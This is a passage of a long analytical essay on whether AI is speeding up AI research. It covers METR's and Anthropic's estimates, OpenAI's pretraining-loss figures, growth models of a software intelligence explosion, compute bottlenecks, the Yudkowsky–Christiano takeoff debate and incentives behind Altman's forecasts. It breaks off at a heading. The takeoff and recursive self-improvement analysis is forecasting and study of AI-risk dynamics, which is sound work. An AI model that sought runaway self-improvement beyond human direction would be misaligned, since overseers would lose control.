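Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) why AI must have made Anthropic's researchers far more than twice as productive if it doubled the company's overall progress.

AI models improve through better methods and more training compute. Suppose each contributes 0.5 to a normal rate of progress of 1. If compute keeps growing at the same pace, better methods must contribute 1.5, three times as much as before, to double the total rate to 2. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

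Finding better methods takes computing power for experiments as well as researchers' labour. In the simple model Cotra uses, the two matter equally:

rate of finding better methods = constant × √(labour × experiment compute).

If experiment compute stays the same, labour has to rise fourfold to double the rate of research progress and ninefold to triple it. Cotra raises the ninefold estimate to about tenfold because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally reported a twelvefold gain.

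The match between ten and twelve is weaker support than it looks, because staff reports have been unreliable and slightly different weights in the formula would give a very different answer. The calculation also assumes that AI caused all of the doubling, whereas METR thinks AI caused most of it.

Cotra's formula is more useful for turning an impression of productivity into an estimate of progress. Suppose AI makes researchers twice as productive, the top of the median range in METR's survey. If the compute for experiments stays the same, they find better methods √2, or about 1.4, times as fast. If methods contribute half of all progress, the models improve only about 1.2 times as fast, even though the researchers may rightly feel that AI has transformed their work.

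### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, includes a threshold for AI-driven acceleration. As Cotra describes the July 2026 version, Anthropic crosses the threshold when it observes or expects its overall progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The speedup must also plausibly come from AI rather than, say, more chips.

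*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public risk report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but short of a doubling. The private version was more tentative, putting the central estimate just below two and adding that Anthropic might plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed the threshold.

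In an amended S-1 (the filing a company makes before selling shares to the public), Anthropic said on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

The announcement is therefore mostly a forecast and adds little to METR's measurement. The policy lets Anthropic act before a speed-up is certain, which is sensible for a safety rule because waiting for proof could mean acting too late. But this also means Anthropic can meet its acceleration threshold before anyone has observed progress at twice the old rate. METR's figure of about two doesn't establish that progress has doubled by the policy's standard, because METR's baseline was March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy's baseline is the fastest earlier period.

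### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published a different kind of measurement, showing how well its models predict text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote that the disclosure would show competitors where OpenAI stood, but that the industry urgently needed shared safety measures. He proposed that companies use the numbers to agree on limits.

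A language model first goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text, called a token. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the measurement with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester shows the model the first three words and records the probability it gives to "chocolate". Repeating this for every token in a long text gives the loss, also called log-perplexity:

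loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N.

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the correct first token, p₂ the probability it gave to the correct second token, and so on for all N tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a later model that produced groundbreaking results in mathematics about 0.76. The typical probability given to the correct token therefore rose from 37% with GPT-3.5 to 47% with the later model.

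OpenAI tested the models on part of its own codebase that it had kept out of training. A model that had seen the test text could score well by recalling it.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, plotted the loss of 13 OpenAI models against their release dates and fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year along the first line and 0.156 a year along the second, 7.1 times as fast. They left OpenAI's unreleased model out of the fit.

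An acceleration is surprising because of what researchers know about scaling. As training compute C grows, loss usually follows a formula like this:

loss = E + A / C^a.

E is the part of the text that no model could predict, and A and a are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. More compute shrinks only the part above E. Suppose that part is 0.40, and each tenfold increase in compute removes a tenth of it. The first increase lowers the loss by 0.040, the second by 0.036 and the third by 0.032. If compute grows by the same factor every year, the yearly improvement should keep shrinking. A sevenfold increase in the yearly improvement means something changed, such as how fast compute grew or how well OpenAI used it.

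The "seven times" figure reflects the slow earlier period as much as the fast recent one. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 in 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that it then barely moved for almost three years, until GPT-5.2. The one big exception was GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from February 2025, which scored about as well as the much later GPT-5.5. So part of the progress in 2026 only brought OpenAI's main models to a level GPT-4.5 had already reached.

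### Other explanations for the falling loss

The simplest explanation is that OpenAI fixed its pretraining. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the pseudonymous writer gw argues that the company had failed for two years to scale pretraining up, then solved the problem and applied two years of human research all at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had similarly described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud. By then OpenAI also had far more chips than its earlier training runs used, so it could follow Spud with several larger runs in quick succession. gw calls this explanation the "null hypothesis to beat".

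The timing supports gw's explanation for the start of the new decline. GPT-5.3, the first model in that decline, came out in early February, so OpenAI must have pretrained it when its researchers still made only modest use of coding agents. Agents could have contributed much more to GPT-6.2, which came out in November, so AI may have helped sustain an acceleration that people began.

Raschka wishes OpenAI had published a chart of loss against training compute, which would help to separate the causes. If the new models lie on the same curve as the old ones, bigger training runs explain the fall. If they have a lower loss for the same compute, OpenAI found better methods, though the chart would not show whether people or AI found them.

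Some of the change could also come from the test itself. OpenAI could have lowered the loss by training on more code, which would make a model better at predicting code but not much better at anything else. OpenAI also changed how its models divide text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the new tokens are longer on average. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so if OpenAI didn't correct for this, its figures would understate how much models improved in 2024 and exaggerate the later acceleration. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the graph was an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubted it, but noted that OpenAI admits the test set is small.

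Even if loss really were falling seven times as fast, that would not mean AI was advancing seven times as fast. Anthropic's chief science officer notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. The models became much more capable between 2023 and 2025 while their loss hardly changed. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that the capability of open-weight models, which anyone can download, rises about half as fast as usual when loss stays constant. This suggests that roughly half of their progress comes from something other than better prediction, though OpenAI's models may differ.

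### What Altman could have known in February 2026

Altman could not have relied on METR's assessment of Anthropic, which took place six months later at a rival company. When Altman spoke, the most direct public experiment was still the 2025 trial, which found a 19% slowdown, though he had good reason to think newer tools were better.

Altman could also point to METR's public measure of progress, which tracks the length of tasks that AI can complete about half the time, based on how long the tasks take people. *METR Time Horizons* reports that this length had been doubling about every three and a half months in the most recent data, compared with every seven months in METR's original estimate. The faster doubling is a good reason to expect more capable models soon, but it doesn't show that AI was doing the research, since reasoning training had also sped up progress.

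Pretraining loss was probably Altman's best private evidence. OpenAI had long tracked its models' loss on its own code. *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on that model, quotes staff joking that a model is its loss on the company's codebase. A developer can measure loss while a model is still training, so by 20 February Altman could have known the result for GPT-5.3 and perhaps early results for Spud. After nearly three years in which loss had hardly changed, he could well have concluded from those results that the takeoff would be faster than he had thought.

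They would not have shown him how much AI was speeding up the research. If Brockman and gw are right about Spud, Altman was looking mainly at the results of two years of human work. If he had instead relied on his researchers' impressions, and they were right that AI had doubled their productivity, overall progress would have been about 20% faster according to Cotra's simple model.

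## Whether faster research leads to a faster takeoff

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to outdo people at every intellectual task could also design better machines, so "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) explains why "unquestionably" goes too far. Even after AI takes over all the research, progress can fizzle out if each improvement is harder to find than the last, or if the research runs short of something AI can't supply.

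Altman's remarks in New Delhi suggest a version of Good's argument that needs five premises.

| Premise | Whether Altman stated it in New Delhi |
|---|---|
| AI already speeds up AI research | Only in The Decoder's paraphrase |
| The speed-up grows as AI improves | No |
| Each improvement helps the research by more than the rising difficulty of the work slows it | No |
| Nothing else, such as a shortage of chips or data, holds the research back | No |
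| The resulting progress reaches most intellectual work, beyond programming and mathematics | No |

Altman did say that the takeoff will be faster than he had thought, which is the conclusion. But he had once accepted something like the first two premises without drawing that conclusion. According to Heath, Altman predicted at DealBook in December 2024 that after AGI "things grow faster", but he still expected a long stretch before superintelligence.

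By late 2026 there was good evidence for both premises. METR had estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, and AI's help was spreading from writing code to making decisions. According to Cunningham and colleagues, when Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers, models released in 2025 did better half of the time, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time. The serious disagreements are about the rising difficulty of research, chips and how far the progress spreads.

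### A feedback loop that accelerates or fizzles out

Most of the work on rising difficulty uses a growth model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to AI, it tracks software efficiency, A, which is how much a company gets out of a given amount of computing power. If A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many copies of an equally good AI. The model's main equation is

growth rate of A = constant × E^λ × A^(−β).

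E is research effort. The exponent λ allows for researchers getting in one another's way or duplicating work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. For example, AI researchers could remove duplicated text from their training data only once, and then had to find another improvement. If effort stays the same, each doubling of A lowers the growth rate by 24% when β is 0.4 and by 43% when β is 0.8.

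While people do the research, E grows only as fast as the company can hire. Once AI does the research, twice the efficiency means twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so E rises in proportion to A and the equation becomes

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β).

Growth therefore speeds up if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if r = λ/β is greater than 1. The ratio r is the returns to research effort, the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Suppose λ is 0.6 and the first doubling after AI takes over lasts six months. If β is 0.4, r is 1.5 and each doubling takes about 13% less time than the one before. If β is 0.8, r is 0.75 and each doubling takes about 15% more time.

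| | r = 1.5 | r = 1 | r = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second doubling | 5.2 months | 6 months | 6.9 months |
| Sixth doubling | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| Tenth doubling | 1.7 months | 6 months | 21 months |
| All ten, for a gain of about 1,000 times | 2.9 years | 5 years | 10.1 years |

With r at 1.5, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would take less than four years in total, and the formula would then give infinite efficiency. This is the mathematical form of a software intelligence explosion, meaning runaway progress from better algorithms alone. Real efficiency can't become infinite, so the formula must break down before then, but nobody knows how much earlier.

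It also has no limit on how much research can happen at once. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Epoch AI, 2025), Ho and Whitfill point out that even an unlimited number of brilliant researchers couldn't make unlimited progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for experiments to finish and some discoveries have to come before others.

### Estimates of r

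Researchers can estimate r from historical data. If research effort and software efficiency have both grown at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Ege Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI did this for chess programs, which have a long and well-documented history. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought later did it for several kinds of software in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), and Davidson and Thomas Houlden followed with *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025). Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares a new estimate with these older ones.

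| Source | Basis | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several kinds of software | none given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the computing power needed to run language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

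Most of these ranges include 1, so the data don't show whether the loop would accelerate. The highest central estimate, 1.89 for language models, measures research effort by the number of published papers. That count leaves out ideas borrowed from other fields, and language models have borrowed a good deal from computer vision. When Ho and Whitfill instead used OpenAI's staff and computing power, the growth rates implied an r just under 1. This measure is incomplete too, because OpenAI also learns from academic research by people it doesn't employ.

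How far r is from 1 matters more than whether it is above or below 1. If r is 1.07 and λ is again 0.6, each doubling is less than 3% shorter than the last, and ten doublings take about 53 months instead of 60, so a company could cross the threshold for an explosion and hardly notice for years.

The numerator, the growth rate of efficiency, is even less certain than the denominator, the growth rate of research staff. Tadepalli pooled four estimates of efficiency growth, which differ by more than a factor of ten. One, based on the falling cost of getting a fixed score on a science test, has efficiency rising 3.2 times a year. Another comes from Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained old model designs with and without particular inventions. They accounted for a gain of nearly 7,000 times between 2012 and 2023, but almost all of it depended on training at large scale. The gain that would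 have applied at any scale was only about 2.6 times over the whole period. Dividing by Tadepalli's figure for staff growth gives an r of about 1.4 for the science-test estimate and about 0.1 for the scale-independent one.

If most software progress works only alongside bigger training runs, better algorithms can't sustain a takeoff by themselves. Cunningham and colleagues take this possibility seriously, but they suggest that companies had good reason to look for methods that work well at large scale because they expected to have more chips every year. With a fixed supply of chips, the companies might have found different methods.

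The Jones model also treats quality and quantity of research as interchangeable. In Tadepalli's example, it implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's early GPT models. That is hard to believe, so Tadepalli splits the problem in two. AI has to use less compute on the tasks it can already do, and it has to take over new tasks fast enough that the ones left to people don't hold everything up. Greater efficiency alone would leave everyone waiting for the human researchers, while taking over more tasks without it would spread the same chips across more work.

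Tadepalli used METR's data on the length of task AI can complete to estimate how fast AI takes over tasks, and calculated that each doubling of that length automates about 60% of the remaining human work. This gave returns of about 3.45, while the returns on efficiency were the 1.07 in the table. Both have to exceed 1 for an explosion, and they did in 49% of simulations that varied all the uncertain numbers. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a 49% chance of an explosion, since the percentage depends on the ranges used in the simulations. The model also leaves out the computing power that experiments need, which is sceptics' main concern.

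### How strong the loop was in 2026

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether the loop was already self-sustaining, meaning progress would keep accelerating even if the supply of chips and human researchers stopped growing. They measured AI's ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined score that METR later used at Anthropic. In their data, tripling software efficiency adds about seven points to the score, and the next tripling takes about three times as much research effort. So the loop keeps going only if each extra point makes research roughly 15% more productive.

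Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was little sign that AI made engineers faster. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold speedup. Even if the whole speedup was real, it works out to about 9% per point, well short of 15%.

The true figure was probably lower. By Cotra's square-root formula, making researchers four times as productive only doubles research effort, which over 16 points is a little over 4% per point. The twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff informally reported in the autumn would give about 8% per point.

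These are averages, though, and the latest points may help much more than the early ones. Cunningham and colleagues note that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2, and they think the return has been rising. They don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

The doubling that METR found at Anthropic is compatible with a feedback loop that could not yet sustain itself, because companies were also adding chips and staff and giving AI a larger share of their chips. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months, which is possible only when the share starts out small.

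### A short takeoff without a runaway

The length of a takeoff depends on how fast it starts as well as on r, though much of the debate treats r = 1 as the line between a fast takeoff and a slow one. If automating research made progress ten times as fast from the first day, the first doubling would take 18 days instead of six months. Ten doublings would then take about a year even with r at 0.75, which would be a very fast takeoff even though progress would be slowing down the whole time. If the first doubling took three years, ten doublings would take more than 17 years even with r at 1.5.

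Davidson and Houlden's forecast allows for this. They assume that AI has fully automated AI research, and they estimate the size of the initial jump and the limits of software efficiency as well as r. They think there would then be about a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten. These figures rest on informed guesses about inputs nobody has measured, but they show that someone can think a short, sharp acceleration likely and an extreme one unlikely.

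Nobody knows how many doublings separate AGI from superintelligence. At a threefold gain per year, a common estimate of the recent pace, ten doublings take a little over six years. If superintelligence needs three doublings, the takeoff could be short even without a feedback loop. If it needs thirty, a shortage of chips or ideas might stop even a strong loop first. Altman's forecast of superintelligence within a few years depends on the number of doublings as much as on r.

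### Whether chips hold the research back

AI researchers need chips for their experiments, just as human ones do. The worked example above leaves this out, because research effort in it rises in proportion to the number of AI researchers.

Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing power accounts for about two-thirds of what AI companies spend on research. Under a standard economic formula, in which extra researchers still help but do less good without extra chips, estimates of r that omit computing power should therefore be divided by three. This lowers their estimate for language models from 1.89 to 0.63 and puts all their estimates below 1.

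The size of the problem depends on how well careful thought can replace experiments. Economists express this as the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, enough thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. If it is below 1, extra thinking helps less and less, and research effort has a ceiling for a given supply of chips. When the two inputs start out equally important, unlimited thinking multiplies research effort by at most

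2^(σ / (1 − σ)).

The ceiling on the speed-up is 2 when σ is 0.5 and 4 when σ is two-thirds. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* uses a σ of about 0.83, which gives a ceiling of about 30. Small differences in σ therefore make a large difference to the maximum speed-up.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ using data on wages, staff numbers and chip prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. As computing power got cheaper compared with people, the companies moved their spending towards chips. That gives a σ of 2.58, so thinking and computing power look like good substitutes and a runaway is possible.

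Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption. A small experiment may not tell researchers much about a huge model, so progress may depend on how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of the biggest models. Chips got cheaper, but the biggest models grew faster, so each of these experiments became more expensive. The companies kept paying for them anyway. Under this assumption, σ is estimated at about zero, which means that extra thinking without extra experiments achieves nothing. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

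The two results support opposite conclusions, and the second rests on weaker data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was always a third of the power used for training. As a result, the number of large experiments a company can run never changes in their data, although the second version is about that number. They acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI used 90% of its 2024 research and development computing power for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. That ratio is very different, though the two sources may define training and research differently.

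People who expect a fast takeoff see several ways around the bottleneck. Better researchers waste fewer experiments, because they choose more promising ideas, catch bugs before a run starts and learn more from small tests. More efficient software also lets the same chips run more experiments on models of a given ability. This helps less if researchers always need to test at the size of the latest model, since developers will make that model large enough to use whatever chips are available. The supply of chips is also growing. According to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3 times a year, so a two-year takeoff would end with roughly eleven times the capacity it started with.

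Even a firm bottleneck could allow a large burst of progress. Suppose a company reaches the ceiling of 30 on the first day. If the normal pace is one doubling every six months, the first doubling takes six days. The pace then falls as ideas get harder to find. With β at 0.8, it returns to normal after about six doublings, which take seven months. With β at 0.4, it takes about twelve doublings and 17 months, by which time software is some 4,000 times as efficient. If the ceiling is 4, the burst ends after three to five doublings. So the bottleneck is a strong argument against unlimited acceleration but a weaker one against a takeoff of a year or two, unless σ is as low as Whitfill and Wu's second estimate.

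OpenAI kept buying as many chips as it could in 2026, which suggests that it did not expect software alone to be enough. But it would have wanted many of those chips anyway, to serve customers.

### Whether the progress would spread

An AI that rapidly got better at AI research would not automatically get better at medicine, law or running a company. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. Only the narrow abilities have to improve for AI to keep speeding up AI research. They think narrow abilities are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term, with fast progress where a computer can check the answer, such as in software and mathematics, and slow progress in messier fields. The famous proofs of autumn 2026 fit this pattern well.

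Acceleration can also stall if AI speeds up only part of the research. Amdahl's law applies here too, so if AI can improve only the steps that use half of the computing power in training, the whole process can become at most twice as efficient. AI progress might then come in spurts, slowing each time AI exhausts the gains in one part of the work, until people make progress on another.

A lack of data could hold back progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge's view that most progress attributed to algorithms has come from better data, for instance from filtering text or building better practice tasks for models. AI can generate mathematics problems and check its own answers inside a data centre, but it has to wait for results from patients to learn whether a medical treatment worked.

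Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a much broader case from similar observations in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world as electricity did, over decades. Factory owners got little from electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings and way of working, and hospitals and courts will have to do something similar. They expect adoption to be even slower in fields where mistakes are dangerous. They also doubt that AI research can escape these limits. The number of AI papers had been growing exponentially, but they saw no matching growth in important new ideas. They noted that the field has a history of crowding around whatever is fashionable, and for decades most researchers neglected neural networks, the technology behind every model in this debate.

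In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects AI to become reliable at many things it used to do only occasionally, but not so intelligent that it transforms whole fields. He thinks it will be far better than people at finding a bug, but that "software will still be software", with largely the same constraints as before.

Some of this looked less convincing by December 2026. AI had transformed parts of mathematics, and OpenAI's researchers had adopted coding agents on a large scale within eight months. An AI company has unusually strong reasons to change how it works, and its product is unusually easy to apply to its own work. Slow adoption elsewhere could stop a takeoff inside such a company only by limiting the revenue that pays for its chips.

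The adoption argument is much stronger against the claim that superintelligence will soon follow in most fields. If AI has to learn medicine or management partly by practising them, hospitals and firms that keep it out also keep it from improving. A believer in fast takeoff can answer that an AI that is good enough at research would find ways for AI to learn from far less experience, as people do. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this, and suggest that a narrow system might discover methods that let models learn quickly while in use. Success at this kind of continual learning, which OpenAI was already working on, would support Altman's forecast more than another famous proof would.

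### What the forecasting models predict

The best-known model of the whole process comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose scenario *AI 2027* described a runaway acceleration of AI research within a couple of years. The group's later *AI Futures Model* (2025) came out two months before Altman spoke. It put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier model had, largely because the forecasters now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. Altman's expectations shifted the other way, towards a faster takeoff, at about the same time.

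METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), published the same month as the interview, dates superintelligence to around mid-2031 in the newer model's fast scenario. That is more than five years after Altman said superintelligence was a few years away. The fast scenario depends on AI automating all coding and then becoming better than any person at choosing which research to pursue.

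METR's researcher found the 33-parameter model very complex and built one with 8 parameters that leaves out both of those developments. Its median date for automating more than 99% of AI research is late 2032. By 2035, research output in most of its simulations is 300 to 3,000 times the starting level, and AI efficiency is 1,000 to 10 million times the starting level. Efficiency that kept tripling every year would rise almost 20,000-fold over nine years, which is well within that range. Very powerful AI could therefore arrive in the 2030s without an explosion if present trends continue for a long time. They may not continue if chips or money run short.

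In mid-2026 the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) added two ways of estimating when AI will automate coding. One starts from how much AI already speeds up researchers' work, and the other from AI companies' revenue. Both improve the forecast by tying it to things that are happening now. But estimates of how much AI helps researchers have been unreliable since METR's first trial, and revenue also depends on prices and marketing.

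Other forecasts vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 survey on the chance that AI's effective computing power, which combines chips and software efficiency, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median expert said 20%, and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong record in forecasting tournaments) said 8%. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI would be able to build its own successor unaided by the end of 2028. The survey and Clark's forecast are about different events, and Clark had seen nine more months of AI progress.

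### Yudkowsky and Christiano

Researchers argued about takeoff long before anyone had data on coding agents. The best-known dispute is between Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has warned about superintelligence since the early 2000s.

Yudkowsky expects a sudden takeoff. He has compared self-improving AI to a nuclear pile. If each splitting atom sets off slightly less than one more on average, the reaction dies away, and if it sets off slightly more than one, the reaction grows until something stops it. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) he also drew on human evolution. Human brains are only a few times larger than those of chimpanzees and have much the same parts, yet people built cities and went to the Moon. A fairly small change in design had produced a huge change in ability, and Yudkowsky thought AI researchers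 might stumble on a similar design change.

Christiano expects the change to be steep but continuous. He argued in *Takeoff speeds* that people will already be using an AI that is mediocre at improving AI before anyone builds one that is excellent at it. Because a great deal of money is at stake, companies will find most of the easy gains early and leave few large ones for a single project. He answered the point about chimpanzees by noting that evolution was not selecting for the ability to produce technology. Chimpanzees gained little from being slightly better at it, so a large improvement was available when conditions changed. AI companies, by contrast, have been trying to make useful systems all along.

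The growth model in this section fits Christiano's view better than Yudkowsky's, though partly because it assumes that progress is smooth. Even with an r of 1.07, which is above the threshold, progress accelerates gradually. Yudkowsky's nuclear pile differs because each generation of a chain reaction takes a fraction of a second, while a generation of AI models takes months. But a smooth curve fitted to past progress can't rule out a new idea that changes the trend.

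In 2022 Christiano gave AI less than an 8% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%. In July 2025 models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores. Yudkowsky's forecast was closer, but he hadn't expected it either, and a two-to-one difference on one question is weak evidence about takeoff.

Altman's "faster than I originally thought" has the same limitation, because it describes speed and the dispute is mainly about suddenness. Someone who had expected a ten-year takeoff would say the same about either Christiano's steep curve or Yudkowsky's jump.

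Later in the year, Altman said that he saw no single tipping point and thought several companies had advanced together. This favours Christiano's view, since in a sudden takeoff one project would be more likely to leave the others behind. METR's findings at Anthropic also fit his view, since AI was speeding up research considerably while people still directed it. Yudkowsky could reply that all this happened before the takeoff he has in mind, and that gradual progress towards the threshold is little evidence of what happens beyond it. Christiano expected AI to transform the world economy before it became vastly more capable than people, but at the end of 2026 AI was overturning mathematics while the economy grew at close to its usual rate.

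## How much Altman's forecast should count as evidence

The growth models and the measurements of 2026 leave the length of the takeoff open, so it is tempting to rely on someone who has seen more. Altman sees OpenAI's models months before the public does, but he also runs a company that constantly needs money. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, gives a way to weigh the two:

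odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance he says it if it is true) / (chance he says it if it is false).

Suppose a listener sees a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) of a takeoff lasting only a few years, and that Altman would predict such a takeoff 90% of the time if it were coming. If he would also predict it 30% of the time when it wasn't coming, his statement triples the odds and the listener should move to 43%. If he would predict it 60% of the time when it wasn't coming, the listener should move only to 27%. Nobody has measured these percentages. Altman would surely talk about a fast takeoff if he saw one coming, so people who argue over his credibility are disagreeing about how readily he would talk about one even if he didn't.

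### What Altman can see

In February 2026 OpenAI was training a model that could solve research-level mathematics problems, and Altman may have known pretraining results that the company did not publish until November. Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* quotes him asking people in early September to take OpenAI's word that it had "much, much, much more capable models coming soon". People who did so were right to, because about a week later OpenAI announced that an unreleased system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow with a million-dollar prize.

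But Altman himself had not expected that result so soon, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). Early access lets him see how good the next model is, but the length of a takeoff depends on later models, which nobody has built yet.

Altman also thinks that building AI helps people recognize this kind of change. In OpenAI's *Sam Altman on Building the Future of AI* (2026), the transcript of an April event, a speaker who is evidently Altman (the speaker labels are muddled) recalls that OpenAI's researchers became obsessed with COVID in early 2020. They put copper on door handles and planned to work from home, and a journalist mocked them. Before the lockdown, he walked through the city for hours and saw one other person in a mask. He said that "something about working on exponential makes you understand these things better", and that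 he now had the same feeling about AI.

The COVID story is weaker evidence than it sounds. Case counts were public, so the researchers' advantage was that they took them seriously, which outsiders could do too. People are also more likely to remember alarms that proved correct, and a story about an exponential that flattened out would not have been included in the talk.

Altman also described a faster takeoff as "stressful and anxiety-inducing". A statement that hurts the speaker usually deserves extra weight, but this one probably did him little harm in February, because calling a product frightening implies that it is powerful, and investors were lining up. By September, talk of danger was more damaging. Shontell (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s exclusive interview with Fortune’s Alyson Shontell*, reports that markets were mostly down as investors weighed the prospect of the AI industry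 slowing itself. His autumn warnings are therefore better evidence of sincerity than his February remark in New Delhi.

Any private information behind Altman's February remark has since lost most of its value. By December, OpenAI had released several stronger models and published its record of pretraining loss, and METR had studied Anthropic from the inside. A reader who has already taken these developments into account and then treats Altman's remark as further evidence is partly counting the same evidence twice.

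### What OpenAI was raising at the time

On 19 February 2026, the day before Express Adda, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Funding on Track to Top $100 Billion in Latest Round* (2026) reported that OpenAI was close to finalising the first phase of a record funding round. OpenAI announced the deal eight days later in *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026). Amazon would invest $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each, at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money. More investors then joined, and the round closed at $122 billion, bringing the valuation to $852 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026).

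A condition of Amazon's investment in OpenAI may bear directly on claims about AGI. Only $15 billion was due by the end of March. GeekWire found in the filings that Amazon must pay the other $35 billion if OpenAI goes public or reaches a milestone whose definition the companies redacted. The Standard's *Amazon’s US$50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* carries an earlier report that the milestone was AGI, but Reuters could not verify that report.

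Altman told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached," and GeekWire took this to mean that the contract had no AGI clause. But he ruled out only deals that end at AGI, so the contract could still include a payment triggered by AGI. If the report was right, OpenAI had a financial reason, worth $35 billion, to want AGI to arrive, under some definition, before the commitment lapses at the end of 2028.

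One answer in New Delhi is unlikely to have influenced any of this investment. The investors had been negotiating for months, and people who invest $30 billion don't usually rely on remarks at a newspaper's live event. But Altman has a constant incentive to describe superintelligence as near. Bloomberg wrote that OpenAI was preparing to spend trillions on infrastructure, which makes sense only if AI becomes far more valuable than it is now. Researchers choosing between employers may also prefer the company that seems closest to superintelligence. Because Altman has this incentive whether or not anything has changed, his claim that superintelligence is near is less informative.

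Altman also didn't say how long the takeoff would last or give a date by which he could be proved wrong. An honest but uncertain person might be just as vague, so this isn't a sign of bad faith, but it means he risked very little by making the remark.

Investment also makes such a forecast harder to check. If investors believe superintelligence is close, they pay for more chips, which speed up the research. A forecast made for bad reasons could therefore help bring about what it predicts.

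### The charge of hype

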